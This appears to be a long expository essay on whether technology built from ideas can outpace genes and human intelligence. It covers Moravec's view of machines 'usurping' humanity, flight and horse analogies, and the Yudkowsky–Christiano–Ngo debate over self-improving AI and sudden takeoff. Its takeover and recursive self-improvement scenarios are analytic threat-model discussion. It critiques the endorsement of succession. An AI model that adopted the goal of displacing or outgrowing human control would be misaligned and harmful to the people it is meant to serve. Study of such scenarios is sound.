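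Culture can also work against genes. Birth rates in many countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, partly because people have contraception and other plans for their lives. If birth rates stayed that low everywhere for long enough, there would be far fewer copies of human genes. This still wouldn't be a takeover in Cairns-Smith's sense, because DNA would still direct the development of children's bodies, and nothing else has begun to do that. Genes and culture are currently two hereditary systems with mostly different functions.

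### Moravec's welcome

Moravec welcomed the future he forecast. He wrote in *Mind Children* that a world in which machines have "usurped" the human race would be "not oblivion", and he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. In the interview *Superhumanism*, Platt (1995) presents him as thinking the outcome desirable as well as inevitable. He also thought the alternative was worse. Elon University's record of his predictions quotes him as saying that "most of us would starve" if people tried to reverse the evolution of technology.

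The last point is a good reason not to abandon technology, but it isn't a reason to build successors. People could keep tractors, medicines and a great deal of AI without building machines that can reproduce on their own.

The more serious objection is that a takeover can succeed without preserving anything worth having. Each step happens because the new material is useful at the time or copies itself well. No step requires the successors to care about what their predecessors valued, or to have any experiences. Moravec expected machines to become conscious, but machines with no inner life could displace people in the same way. Calling the machines "children" makes the prospect sound better than the argument justifies. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because they love their children and share a good deal with them, and parents don't normally expect their children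 to drive them out.

Moravec described a way for people to avoid being left behind. In *After Life*, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, and a computer simulates each layer before the surgeon removes it. At the end, the patient's mind is running on a machine. If the result is the same person, the patient has a reason to welcome the new world. But machines could become independent without this technology, long before anyone developed it. Moravec also expected the transferred minds to exchange memories until most of what each one remembered had happened to somebody else. He accepted that identity would then lose its present meaning, so the transfer might not give people the survival they hoped for.

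Moravec borrowed Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker and wrote that humans, who can foresee a little, can now "guide the watchmaker's hand". If so, people have some choice about the takeover, and those who don't want successors can refuse to automate the last few tasks machines need for their own reproduction. That would require agreement among companies and countries that each stand to gain from automating those tasks first.

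## Why technology built from ideas can replace what genes built

A machine can take over an evolved organ's job without reproducing itself. The argument from ideas and genes is more modest than Moravec's because it concerns one ability at a time. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) makes it with the example of flight. Birds seemed slightly magical until little more than a century ago, when two bicycle repairmen built an aeroplane. People now cross oceans in a few hours, which no bird can do. Lemire thinks we overestimate the complexity of whatever biology does until we find our own way to do it, and calls this the "biological-supremacy myth".

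In full, the argument goes like this:

1. An adaptation solves a problem, such as staying in the air, and the same problem may have other solutions.
2. Ideas search for solutions faster than genes do.
3. Engineers can use materials and sources of energy that organisms can't.
4. For these reasons, technology has already overtaken many adaptations.
5. Intelligence is an adaptation too.
6. Therefore technology can overtake intelligence.

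The conclusion is only that technology could overtake human intelligence. It gives no basis for predicting when this would happen or what would happen to people afterward.

An adaptation usually solves several problems at once. An albatross's wing has to keep the bird in the air, and it also has to grow from an egg, fold away on the nest and heal after an injury. An engineer who only needs a machine to stay in the air has an easier task, but the machine will do less than the wing does.

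### Why ideas search faster

Ideas have four advantages over genes as a way of finding designs.

**People can aim their changes.** Mutations are blind, meaning that an organism's needs don't influence which mutations it gets. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, places human invention partway between blind variation and a fully directed process, in which every change would be an improvement. People predict what a change will do before they try it, and experts guess better than novices because they know more about the problem. But inventors also produce many failed contraptions and false theories, which a fully directed process would not. Dietrich compares blind variation to climbing a new route by trial and error, and a fully directed process to climbing with a rope hanging from the top.

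Partial foresight can save a lot of time. If a fraction $p$ of new variants are improvements, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to find one. Suppose one in 10,000 random changes improves a design, but one in 50 of an engineer's ideas does. The engineer then needs an average of 50 attempts instead of 10,000.

But foresight seems to help more with small improvements than with large ones. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, people only partly understand most of the things they use. That is enough for gradual improvement, but big leaps typically come from luck and from combining existing ideas. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* argues that choosing innovations for their benefits can even do harm when conditions change. For example, if every farmer in a valley switches to the crop that does best in wet years, they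 will do worse in a drought than farmers who planted a random mixture.

**Improvements can spread directly between peers.** An earlier comparison of cultural and genetic inheritance showed that a useful trick can reach most of a village in a week. Software can spread even faster. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that bacteria must be close together to exchange DNA, while a program can cross the planet in seconds. Populations may also wait less time for a new idea than for a new mutation. The model in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* assumes that at least one innovation is always present before conditions change. This assumption is reasonable for a new way to shape a pot, but much less so for an invention like the transistor.

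**Unfinished technology doesn't have to work.** If gene B is useful only to organisms that have gene A, selection favors B only weakly until A is common. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* describes a hypothetical adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. If the genes occur independently, only one individual in a million ($0.1^6$) has all six. An engineer, by contrast, can leave a half-built engine on a bench for years, or work out the whole design on paper first. But somebody has to pay for those years, so many technologies do have to be useful before they are finished.

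Inventors can borrow parts from unrelated technologies. The Wright brothers, for example, drove their propellers with chains like those on a bicycle, whereas birds can't acquire an organ that evolved in fish. If most big leaps come from combining existing ideas, this ability to borrow may matter more than foresight.

#### How much faster?

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured the difference by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots and houses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The unit was the darwin:

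$$\text{rate} = \frac{|\ln(x_2/x_1)|}{\Delta t}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average size of a feature at the start and the end, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. If arrowheads widen from 20 to 22 millimetres in a century, the rate is $\ln(1.1)/0.0001$, or about 950 darwins.

Measured rates of change tend to be higher over short periods, because over long ones many changes slow down or reverse. Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically changed at about 22,000 darwins and animals at about 14,700, so artefacts changed only 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the rates were about 349 darwins for artefacts and 61 for animals, which means a typical artefact changed in size by 42% and a typical animal by 6%.

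A later study found no such advantage. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues tracked 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, and thousands of novels and medical articles, and found that these changed about as fast as populations of finches, moths and snails. But biologists had studied those animals because they hoped to see them evolve within decades, which biases the comparison against culture. Leroi's team also accept that some technologies may change faster than organisms.

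The studies support the claim that culture often changes faster, but neither measured improvement, so they don't directly test whether culture finds better designs faster. Pots can get thicker for a century and then thinner again without holding water any better, and guitar rock goes in and out of fashion.

Ideas can also go unchanged for a long time. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. In the model in *Game-Changing Innovations*, culture can go through long periods of little change and sudden bursts of innovation with no change in people's biology, because some innovations alter the conditions for further innovation. Ideas therefore have no single speed to compare with the speed of genes. Modern engineering, with its laboratories and published results, is probably much faster than the toolmaking in Perreault's sample.

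### Fuel that muscles can't burn

Organisms have to build themselves from what they can absorb, at temperatures their cells can survive, so they can't smelt steel or refine silicon. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* describes a comparison of how engineers and organisms solve problems, in which technology relied on energy about 60% of the time and biology about 5%. Organisms use few materials and get most of their variety from how they arrange those materials.

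A technology can replace a biological adaptation while it is still very inefficient if it can use other fuels. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into work, whereas muscles convert roughly 20% of the energy they use. Mine owners bought the engines anyway because they could run them on cheap coal, which they couldn't feed to horses.

The same could be true of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single high-end AI chip can draw 50 times as much. That would be a serious problem for an animal that had to find its own food, but it matters much less to a company that can buy electricity.

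### What the record shows

The table compares evolved and engineered performance on four kinds of task. The flight energy figures come from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and the others are rounded typical values.

| Task and measure | Evolved | Engineered | First serious attempt to parity | Not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight: speed | 110 km/h (swift, level flight) | 900 km/h (Boeing 747) | About 110 years | Landing on a branch, feeding on the way |
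| Flight: weight × distance per unit of energy | 2.2 kg·m/J (albatross) | 0.61 kg·m/J (Boeing 747) | Depends on which energy counts | Using the wind as an albatross does |
| Farm work: pulling power | 0.75 kW (horse) | 75 kW (mid-sized tractor) | About 100 years | Eating grass, producing foals |
| Capturing sunlight: share of energy stored or converted | 3–6% (crops, at best) | About 20% (solar panel) | About 70 years | Making sugar, growing from seed |
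| Lifting: load relative to the arm's own weight | 5 (human arm) | 0.25 (light industrial robot arm) | Not reached after 65 years | Sensitive touch, healing |

The times depend on what counts as a serious attempt. For flight, the count starts with George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft. Starting with Leonardo da Vinci's drawings would add about three centuries. For farm work, the count runs from the steam ploughs of the 1850s to the 1950s, when tractors came to outnumber horses and mules on American farms. The first solar cell, made in 1883, converted about 1% of the light that reached it, and a silicon cell reached 6% in 1954. The first industrial robot arm started work in a car factory in 1961.

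Technology has clearly overtaken several adaptations, but the table doesn't show how often it succeeds, since examples like flight and engines come to mind because they worked. A fairer test would choose the problems before looking up the results. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* plans such a test, with 32 candidate problems ranging from jumping to liver function. It would record how long engineers took to match evolution at each, but the project has not yet produced results.

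#### The butterfly and the Boeing

AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with ten flying machines by how far each could fly on a given amount of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flyer's weight.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. A monarch butterfly flies about 350 kilometres per kilojoule and a Boeing 747 about two millimetres, so by distance alone the butterfly is some 170 million times better. When weight is also counted, the Boeing is about three times better, scoring 0.61 to the butterfly's 0.21. The right measure depends on the purpose, since weight matters for moving 400 people across an ocean, but the butterfly's way of flying might be better for sending a tiny sensor across a forest.

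The comparison also depends on which energy is counted. AI Impacts' original study, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), found that the albatross was two to eight times better than the best machine, even when the measure included weight. *flights of wonder*, the post that announced the study, concluded that natural designs were mostly more efficient. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a light solar-powered aircraft, which scored 111.7 and put human designs far ahead.

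That score is too good to be true as a measure of efficiency. In level flight, an aircraft of mass $m$ has to overcome a drag of $mg/G$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $G$ is the glide ratio, the distance it can glide for each metre of height it loses. If a fraction $\eta$ of the energy it uses goes into pushing it forward, then

$$\frac{\text{mass} \times \text{distance}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{\eta G}{g}.$$

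Even with perfect motors, a score of 111.7 would require a glide ratio of about 1,100, but the best gliders reach about 70. The Zephyr scores so well because AI Impacts left out the solar energy the aircraft uses.

The albatross benefits in the same way, because AI Impacts also didn't count the energy it gets from the wind. With a glide ratio of about 20 and muscles that are 20% efficient, an albatross flying on muscle alone would score roughly 0.4, a little below the Boeing. So engineers have probably matched birds at turning fuel into flight, though the albatross still needs very little fuel.

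#### What happened to the horses

Engines were more powerful than horses long before they replaced them. Railways at first created more work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26 million around 1915. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the field work, and by 1960 the number had fallen to about 3 million.

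So a technology can increase demand for an evolved ability for decades and later destroy most of that demand. Rising demand for human workers in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that the demand will last.

Guzey's satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* has a narrator who dismisses planes because each one is specialised and can't do most of what a bird does. Planes changed the world anyway, by doing a few things that people wanted very much. An AI system could likewise have huge effects while lacking many human abilities. But planes had little effect on birds' livelihoods because birds, unlike most people, don't live by selling their work. For most people, the horse, which engines replaced, is a more worrying comparison.

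#### What a leaf does besides catching light

Solar panels capture several times as much of the sun's energy as crops do. This comparison slightly favors panels, because plants store the energy as sugar and other chemicals, while panels only produce electricity. Turning electricity into chemical fuel keeps about 40% of the energy, so a panel that converts 20% of sunlight would store about 8%, which is still more than plants do.

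Plants are far better than solar panels at producing more of themselves. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* describes sugarcane and sugar beet as self-replicating, solar-powered factories. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its area in about two days in good conditions, so one square metre could become about 1,000 in 20 days if the pond were large enough. A solar panel takes around a year to generate the energy used to make it, and a factory has to build the next one.

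Some companies make food or chemicals from sunlight without plants. Knowles argues in *Upgrading photosynthesis* that the main advantage of this is that the equipment can stand on land where crops won't grow, not that it is more efficient. Technology has therefore overtaken plants on one measure, but it hasn't replaced them in their most important job, because nearly all of our food still comes from photosynthesis.

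### Replacing, supplementing and reshaping

Technology can affect an evolved ability in at least three ways. It can replace the ability, as tractors replaced the pulling power of horses. It can supplement the ability, as glasses and telescopes supplement eyesight. It can also reshape the ability by changing which genes help people survive and have children.

The best-known example of reshaping is milk digestion. Young mammals produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the main sugar in milk. Most mammals, including most humans, produce much less lactase after early childhood, and undigested lactose can then cause cramps and diarrhoea. About a third of the world's adults keep producing plenty of lactase, a trait called lactase persistence.

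People in and around Europe were using milk about 9,000 years ago, several thousand years before the mutation that lets most northern Europeans digest milk as adults became common. Different mutations with the same effect spread among herders in East Africa and Arabia. Chance is unlikely to explain why the trait became common independently in several populations that kept dairy animals.

Early dairy farmers also had a cultural solution to the problem of digesting milk, because turning it into yoghurt or hard cheese removes much of the lactose. Genes for digesting lactose still spread, because people who could drink fresh milk had some advantage, perhaps mainly during famines or outbreaks of disease. Culture did not simply replace genes in this case, because dairy farming made a genetic change useful that would otherwise have had very little value.

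But the genetic change was slow. Suppose one person in 100 carries the mutation, carriers leave 5% more children than others, and each child inherits one parent's type. By the same compound growth as before, carriers become the majority after 95 generations, or almost 2,400 years. By contrast, a neighbour can learn to make yoghurt in a day. Today manufacturers add lactase to milk, so people without the mutation can drink it too.

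If AI reshapes human genes by affecting who has children, the change will be too slow to help people keep up with AI in the coming decades.

### How a brain differs from a wing

Intelligence may not be an adaptation in the strict sense, although the argument assumes it is. Selection very likely favoured some of our ancestors' abilities to learn, cooperate and make tools. It is much less likely to have favoured the ability to prove theorems, which nobody did until a few thousand years ago, so that ability is probably a by-product of others. This doesn't matter much to the argument, because engineers can build a machine to do a task whether or not natural selection prepared us for it.

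Two other differences matter more. The first is that the brain produces the ideas. An AI system that is good at research can help design its successor, whereas better planes made their designers cleverer only indirectly, if at all. Everything that makes ideas faster than genes could then apply to improving AI, with fewer human delays. No other case in the table has this kind of feedback, so the time it took to match birds or horses may be a poor guide to the pace of AI. How much the feedback speeds up progress depends on how often researchers, human or AI, must wait for something other than thinking, such as new chips or experimental results.

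Second, current AI systems learned largely from things people wrote. The Wright brothers watched birds, but they didn't build their aeroplane from millions of recordings of birds in flight. A language model starts by learning to predict human text, so it gets a great deal of what people have discovered without rediscovering it. This explains how AI could acquire so many abilities in a few years. Because AI's success is partly due to human culture, it doesn't show that engineers could have built something as capable without that culture.

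AI that learns from people can go beyond what people already know. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance and couldn't have copied it from earlier work, because none existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

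The argument is also harder to make for intelligence than for flight, because humans have ideas as well as genes. Birds have no ideas about aerodynamics, so engineers were competing only with evolved wings. AI has to do better than people who went to school, use computers and work with thousands of others, and the fact that ideas change faster than genes doesn't guarantee that it will.

Pope (2023) makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* against expecting AI to make a sudden leap like our ancestors'. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, but human culture let people pass on much more of what they learned. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so AI can't make the same gain by fixing that problem. This is a good reason not to expect that particular leap again, though AI progress could still speed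 up for other reasons, including AI helping to design itself.

### Theorems and car parts

By late 2026 AI had overtaken people at some intellectual tasks and was well behind at others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. Machines can outperform their biological rivals by using far more of a resource than those rivals could, as Newcomen's engine did.

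Robots are less impressive. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised models do better at narrower jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that is the chance of success with each part, the robot would handle 20 parts without a mistake only about 44% of the time.

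A machine can prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years and still struggle with tasks that any warehouse worker can do. Moravec noted this pattern in the 1980s and suggested that skills such as seeing and moving are hard to engineer because evolution had so long to refine them. Formal mathematics is very recent, so people may never have been especially good at it.

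The advantages of ideas over genes suggest another explanation. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and exactly, so an AI system can try a huge number of steps and keep the ones that work. A robot's mistakes take time and can break things, and a simulation never matches the real world perfectly. People have also written down a great deal of mathematics but very little about how hard to squeeze a paper cup. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap of this kind between tasks whose results are easy to verify and more open-ended ones.

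Robots may still catch up. The models that Artificial Analysis tested weren't built mainly to control bodies, and better simulations could make practice easier. But we shouldn't expect technology to overtake every part of intelligence on a single date, just as it didn't overtake every part of flight on one.

Even in mathematics, whether AI outperforms people depends on what is measured. In the September 2026 declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. By that standard, a certified proof of 17 million lines is worth less until somebody can explain why it works. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was that long, but a version with 76,000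 lines appeared five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

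## The origin of brains and of human intelligence as precedents

AI that helps to design its successors would change how people search for designs, as well as what they find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in 2008 that self-improving AI would be the third event to change the search itself so deeply, after the first replicator and human intelligence. He made the case in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

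### From lucky accidents to cumulative search

*The First World Takeover* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a universe that had no replicators. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that lasted longer than its neighbours passed nothing on to later stars, so anything complicated had to arise by accident. Yudkowsky measures improbability in bits. A 40-bit pattern turns up about once in $2^{40}$ random samples, or roughly a trillion, and a 1,000-bit pattern would probably never turn up anywhere.

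Suppose the first replicator had a chance of $10^{-30}$ of forming in any one place, and then made ten billion copies of itself. Someone sampling places at random would now find it with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Yudkowsky thinks the copying errors mattered far more than this increase. Each error produced a slightly different replicator, and the better ones left more copies, which produced new variants in turn, so for the first time a search could build on its earlier successes.

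The amount of material involved was unimportant by comparison. Any mountain on the early Earth weighed more than all the first replicators together. Replacing several tons of them with a few modern bacteria would have moved life ahead by billions of years while reducing its total mass. Yudkowsky also suggested leaving a small worm, but a reader pointed out that it would soon starve because there were no dead plants for it to eat. An advanced design can therefore be worthless without the other organisms it depends on.

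Another reader objected that lifeless processes search too, since lightning takes a short path to the ground and water flows downhill. But a bolt of lightning doesn't build on the path the previous bolt took, and although a river deepens its own bed, it doesn't pass the result on to other rivers.

Yudkowsky doesn't count the brains of other animals as a second change. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither worked out how, and neither can do the other's job. Humans can design many kinds of things and improve on earlier people's designs. A programmer can put together a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a new complex design.

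Self-improving AI would differ from both precedents because the AI doing the design work could also redesign itself. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but it rarely produced anything that changed how natural selection works (sex and DNA are two exceptions). People have invented writing and science, which improve how they think, but their brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers.

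How much difference self-improvement would make depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose an AI system takes a year to make itself 10% faster, and each later improvement also makes it 10% faster. If every improvement requires 10% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel out and each still takes a year. If the work stays the same, the second takes 1/1.1 of a year, the third $1/1.1^2$, and so on. The total time for any number of improvements is then less than

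$$1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \dots = 11 \text{ years.}$$

No real system could make infinitely many improvements in 11 years, so something else would limit it first. Yudkowsky expects that improvements won't get much harder, because natural selection produced human intelligence without needing exponentially more time for each gain. This is relevant evidence, but natural selection and AI research could run into quite different difficulties.

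### Two observers who have never seen an intelligent being

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans. The Believer thinks that brains with language will soon design complex machines. The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, and is shocked that the Believer means a thousand times as fast.

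The Skeptic is completely wrong, and even the Believer is much too cautious. The Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only a decade. The Skeptic's objections are still sensible. The Skeptic argues that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything like that, and that a handaxe is crude compared with a dividing cell. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, the Skeptic adds, but brains can't use ribosomes to build what they think of. The Skeptic also reasons that because chimpanzees share about 95% of the human genome, they should be about 95% as good at exchanging ideas.

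When a reader asked how this differed from a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He added that AI won't arrive as human intelligence did, and that choosing which events to compare required knowledge from outside the comparison. He meant the dialogue to counter the feeling that a forecast must be wrong because it sounds absurd.

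The dialogue does that well, but someone could write a similar one about a forecast that failed. A Believer might see the first animals with nerve cells and predict complex machines within ten million years. The Skeptic would call this absurd, and would be right. In any case, the sense of absurdity is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2008, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

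The first replicator was also less predictable than AI. According to *The First World Takeover*, nobody could have foreseen it by extending earlier trends. One reader replied that this didn't apply to the debate about AI, because Hanson already expected computer emulations of human brains to bring vast change. Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's history of life but disagreed with him about what followed from it.

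### Brains without technology

Animal brains and human brains with language are different precedents, and they suggest very different speeds.

| Event | What the search keeps | How long large effects took |
|---|---|---|
| First replicator | Inherited changes that help copying | Over a billion years before oxygen built up in the air |
| Animal brains | Very little after the animal dies | Over 500 million years without complex technology |
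| Humans with language | Skills and knowledge that people teach one another | Roughly 300,000 years from the first *Homo sapiens* to farming |

Brains had large effects before humans existed. Predators that could find and chase their prey, for example, changed which animals survived. But the resulting improvements in claws, shells and eyes still came from natural selection. The changes in nervous systems that Barron and colleagues describe, such as loops and parallel processing, also happened long before any animal built a complex machine.

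Someone who takes animal brains as the precedent could therefore expect AI to become good at learning and still have modest effects for a very long time. The human precedent suggests much faster change. AI resembles humans more closely in one important way, because developers can keep and copy what a model has learned. But that similarity comes from knowledge of how AI works, so much of the argument that seems to rest on the analogy with brains rests on that knowledge instead.

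The first replicator isn't a precedent for rapid change either, at least when measured in years. Yudkowsky's claim is about relative speed, that each new kind of search is much faster than the last. Two previous cases give little basis for predicting how much faster the third would be.

### A small distance from chimpanzees

The most common evolutionary argument for a sudden jump in AI is narrower. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress:

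1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is only a little over 1% of the time that animals have had brains.
2. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but they have the same kinds of parts.
3. Humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar.
4. So a fairly small change to a mind can produce an enormous gain in what it can do.
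5. AI developers may come across a change like that.

In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says of possible mind designs that "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Human brains evolved while our ancestors were chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the same kind of brain can also design nuclear power plants, which nothing in our ancestors' lives required.

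Chimpanzees aren't our ancestors, and their lineage has kept evolving since it split from ours. Nobody has observed the common ancestor, so its abilities are partly guesswork. This doesn't affect the argument much, because there is no sign that the common ancestor was any closer than chimpanzees are to building technology such as power plants.

#### How gradually human brains grew

In 2018, the palaeoanthropologist Andrew Du and colleagues analysed the brain volumes of 94 fossils from 13 hominin species that lived between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They found that brain size increased gradually overall, rather than in a sudden jump. Between 64% and 88% of the increase came from growth within lineages, depending on how many species the team counted. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species and the extinction of smaller-brained ones.

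Thomas Püschel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from fossils spanning about seven million years. After allowing for body size, they found that brains grew within species, and grew faster in more recent ones. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that later gains didn't take longer and longer.

The change in each generation was tiny. Typical volumes rose from about 450 to 1,200 cubic centimetres over the 2.7 million years that Du's team studied. With 25-year generations, that is 108,000 generations, so the average increase per generation was

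$$\left(\frac{1200}{450}\right)^{1/108000} - 1 \approx 0.0009\%.$$

The growth may have been less steady than this average suggests. Du's team thought short bursts of selection, separated by pauses, had probably produced the trend, but the fossils are too far apart in time to show the bursts. Skulls also reveal very little about how a brain was wired, so an important change could have occurred without a jump in size.

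Human brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and nearly everything that makes humans so much more powerful than chimpanzees came after that. A sudden change in the brain can't directly explain this gap in power, because the gap opened mostly after brains had reached their present size.

#### What people learn from one another

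Accumulated culture better explains the recent part of the gap. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha knew how to make a local fern called nardoo safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it, probably without preparing it properly, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but lacked knowledge that had taken generations to build up.

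In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. This suggests that humans start with a specific advantage in learning from other people and gain many of their other advantages through it.

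The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the apes, because the experimenters were human and the children had already spent two years among people who point things out to them. Human adults are also much better than chimpanzees at many physical tasks, but they've had far more time to learn from others.

If culture explains most of the gap, the fourth step of the argument from chimpanzees is weaker. A small change in the brain may have been necessary, but the enormous gain also required thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge. AI developers already have that knowledge in written form.

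### Christiano: natural selection wasn't aiming at this

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, gave an influential reply to the argument from chimpanzees. He argued that natural selection did little to favor chimpanzees that were better at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have been possible for a long time without spreading.

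In the breeder's equation, this means the selection differential for cultural skill was close to zero. When circumstances changed and the skill began to help people survive, the differential rose and the skill improved quickly. Even then, natural selection mostly favoured traits that helped individuals. Someone who teaches a neighbour to make a better trap helps the whole group but may gain very little.

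AI developers are always selecting for usefulness. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they will probably find it while the systems are still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily, even if other features of AI change abruptly.

This would be fast progress by ordinary standards. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

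Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this is an argument from ignorance, because it moves from a reason why the human case might not repeat to smooth progress as the default. Whatever natural selection was favouring, the existence of humans proves that a mind like theirs is possible. A system with 95% of the necessary parts may also have much less than 95% of the effect. Yudkowsky points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

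His example of a nuclear reactor shows how sharp a threshold can be. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000 times.

This is a good answer to the claim that small changes can't have huge effects, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold or that developers would cross it unexpectedly. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 had worked out roughly where the threshold was and approached it carefully.

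In late 2026, AI systems that still fail at many ordinary human tasks are proving theorems and writing software. This supports Christiano's view that partly capable AI would matter before AI that can do everything. His economic forecast remains untested, since world output is nowhere near doubling every four years. Yudkowsky also allowed that early systems could be useful, but doubted that they would prevent a later jump.

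### Ngo: developers can overlook things too

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. Ngo gives the first a probability of roughly 50% and the second roughly 30%. If the argument requires both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of holding.

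The first estimate seems too low. One reader's comment, *Are there simple changes to chimps*, argues that such changes must have existed, because otherwise humans wouldn't have evolved. The alternative is that an extremely lucky mutation changed many things at once. On this view, the disagreement is about the second question.

Ngo's reasons for doubting the first are still useful, because some of them suggest that culture could take off suddenly even under steady selection. One is that its value rises steeply as copying gets more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill lasts for an average of

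$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

learners before somebody gets it wrong. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% doubles this from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. A steady improvement in copying can therefore bring a much faster improvement in how much a group remembers. Something similar could happen in AI if a long task fails whenever one step does.

On the second question, Ngo notes that researchers have missed important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks, but today's AI is built from networks with more layers. Developers may also be unable to select directly for what they want. They train models on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to others, which is a little like natural selection producing mathematicians by favouring better toolmakers.

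A late discovery could also have a larger effect than an early one. If an idea doubles what developers get from each unit of computing power, discovering it when they have 100 units gains them the equivalent of another 100, but overlooking it until they have 10,000 gains them the equivalent of another 10,000 all at once. This holds only if ideas and computing power strengthen each other. If one mainly substitutes for the other, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effect of new ideas.

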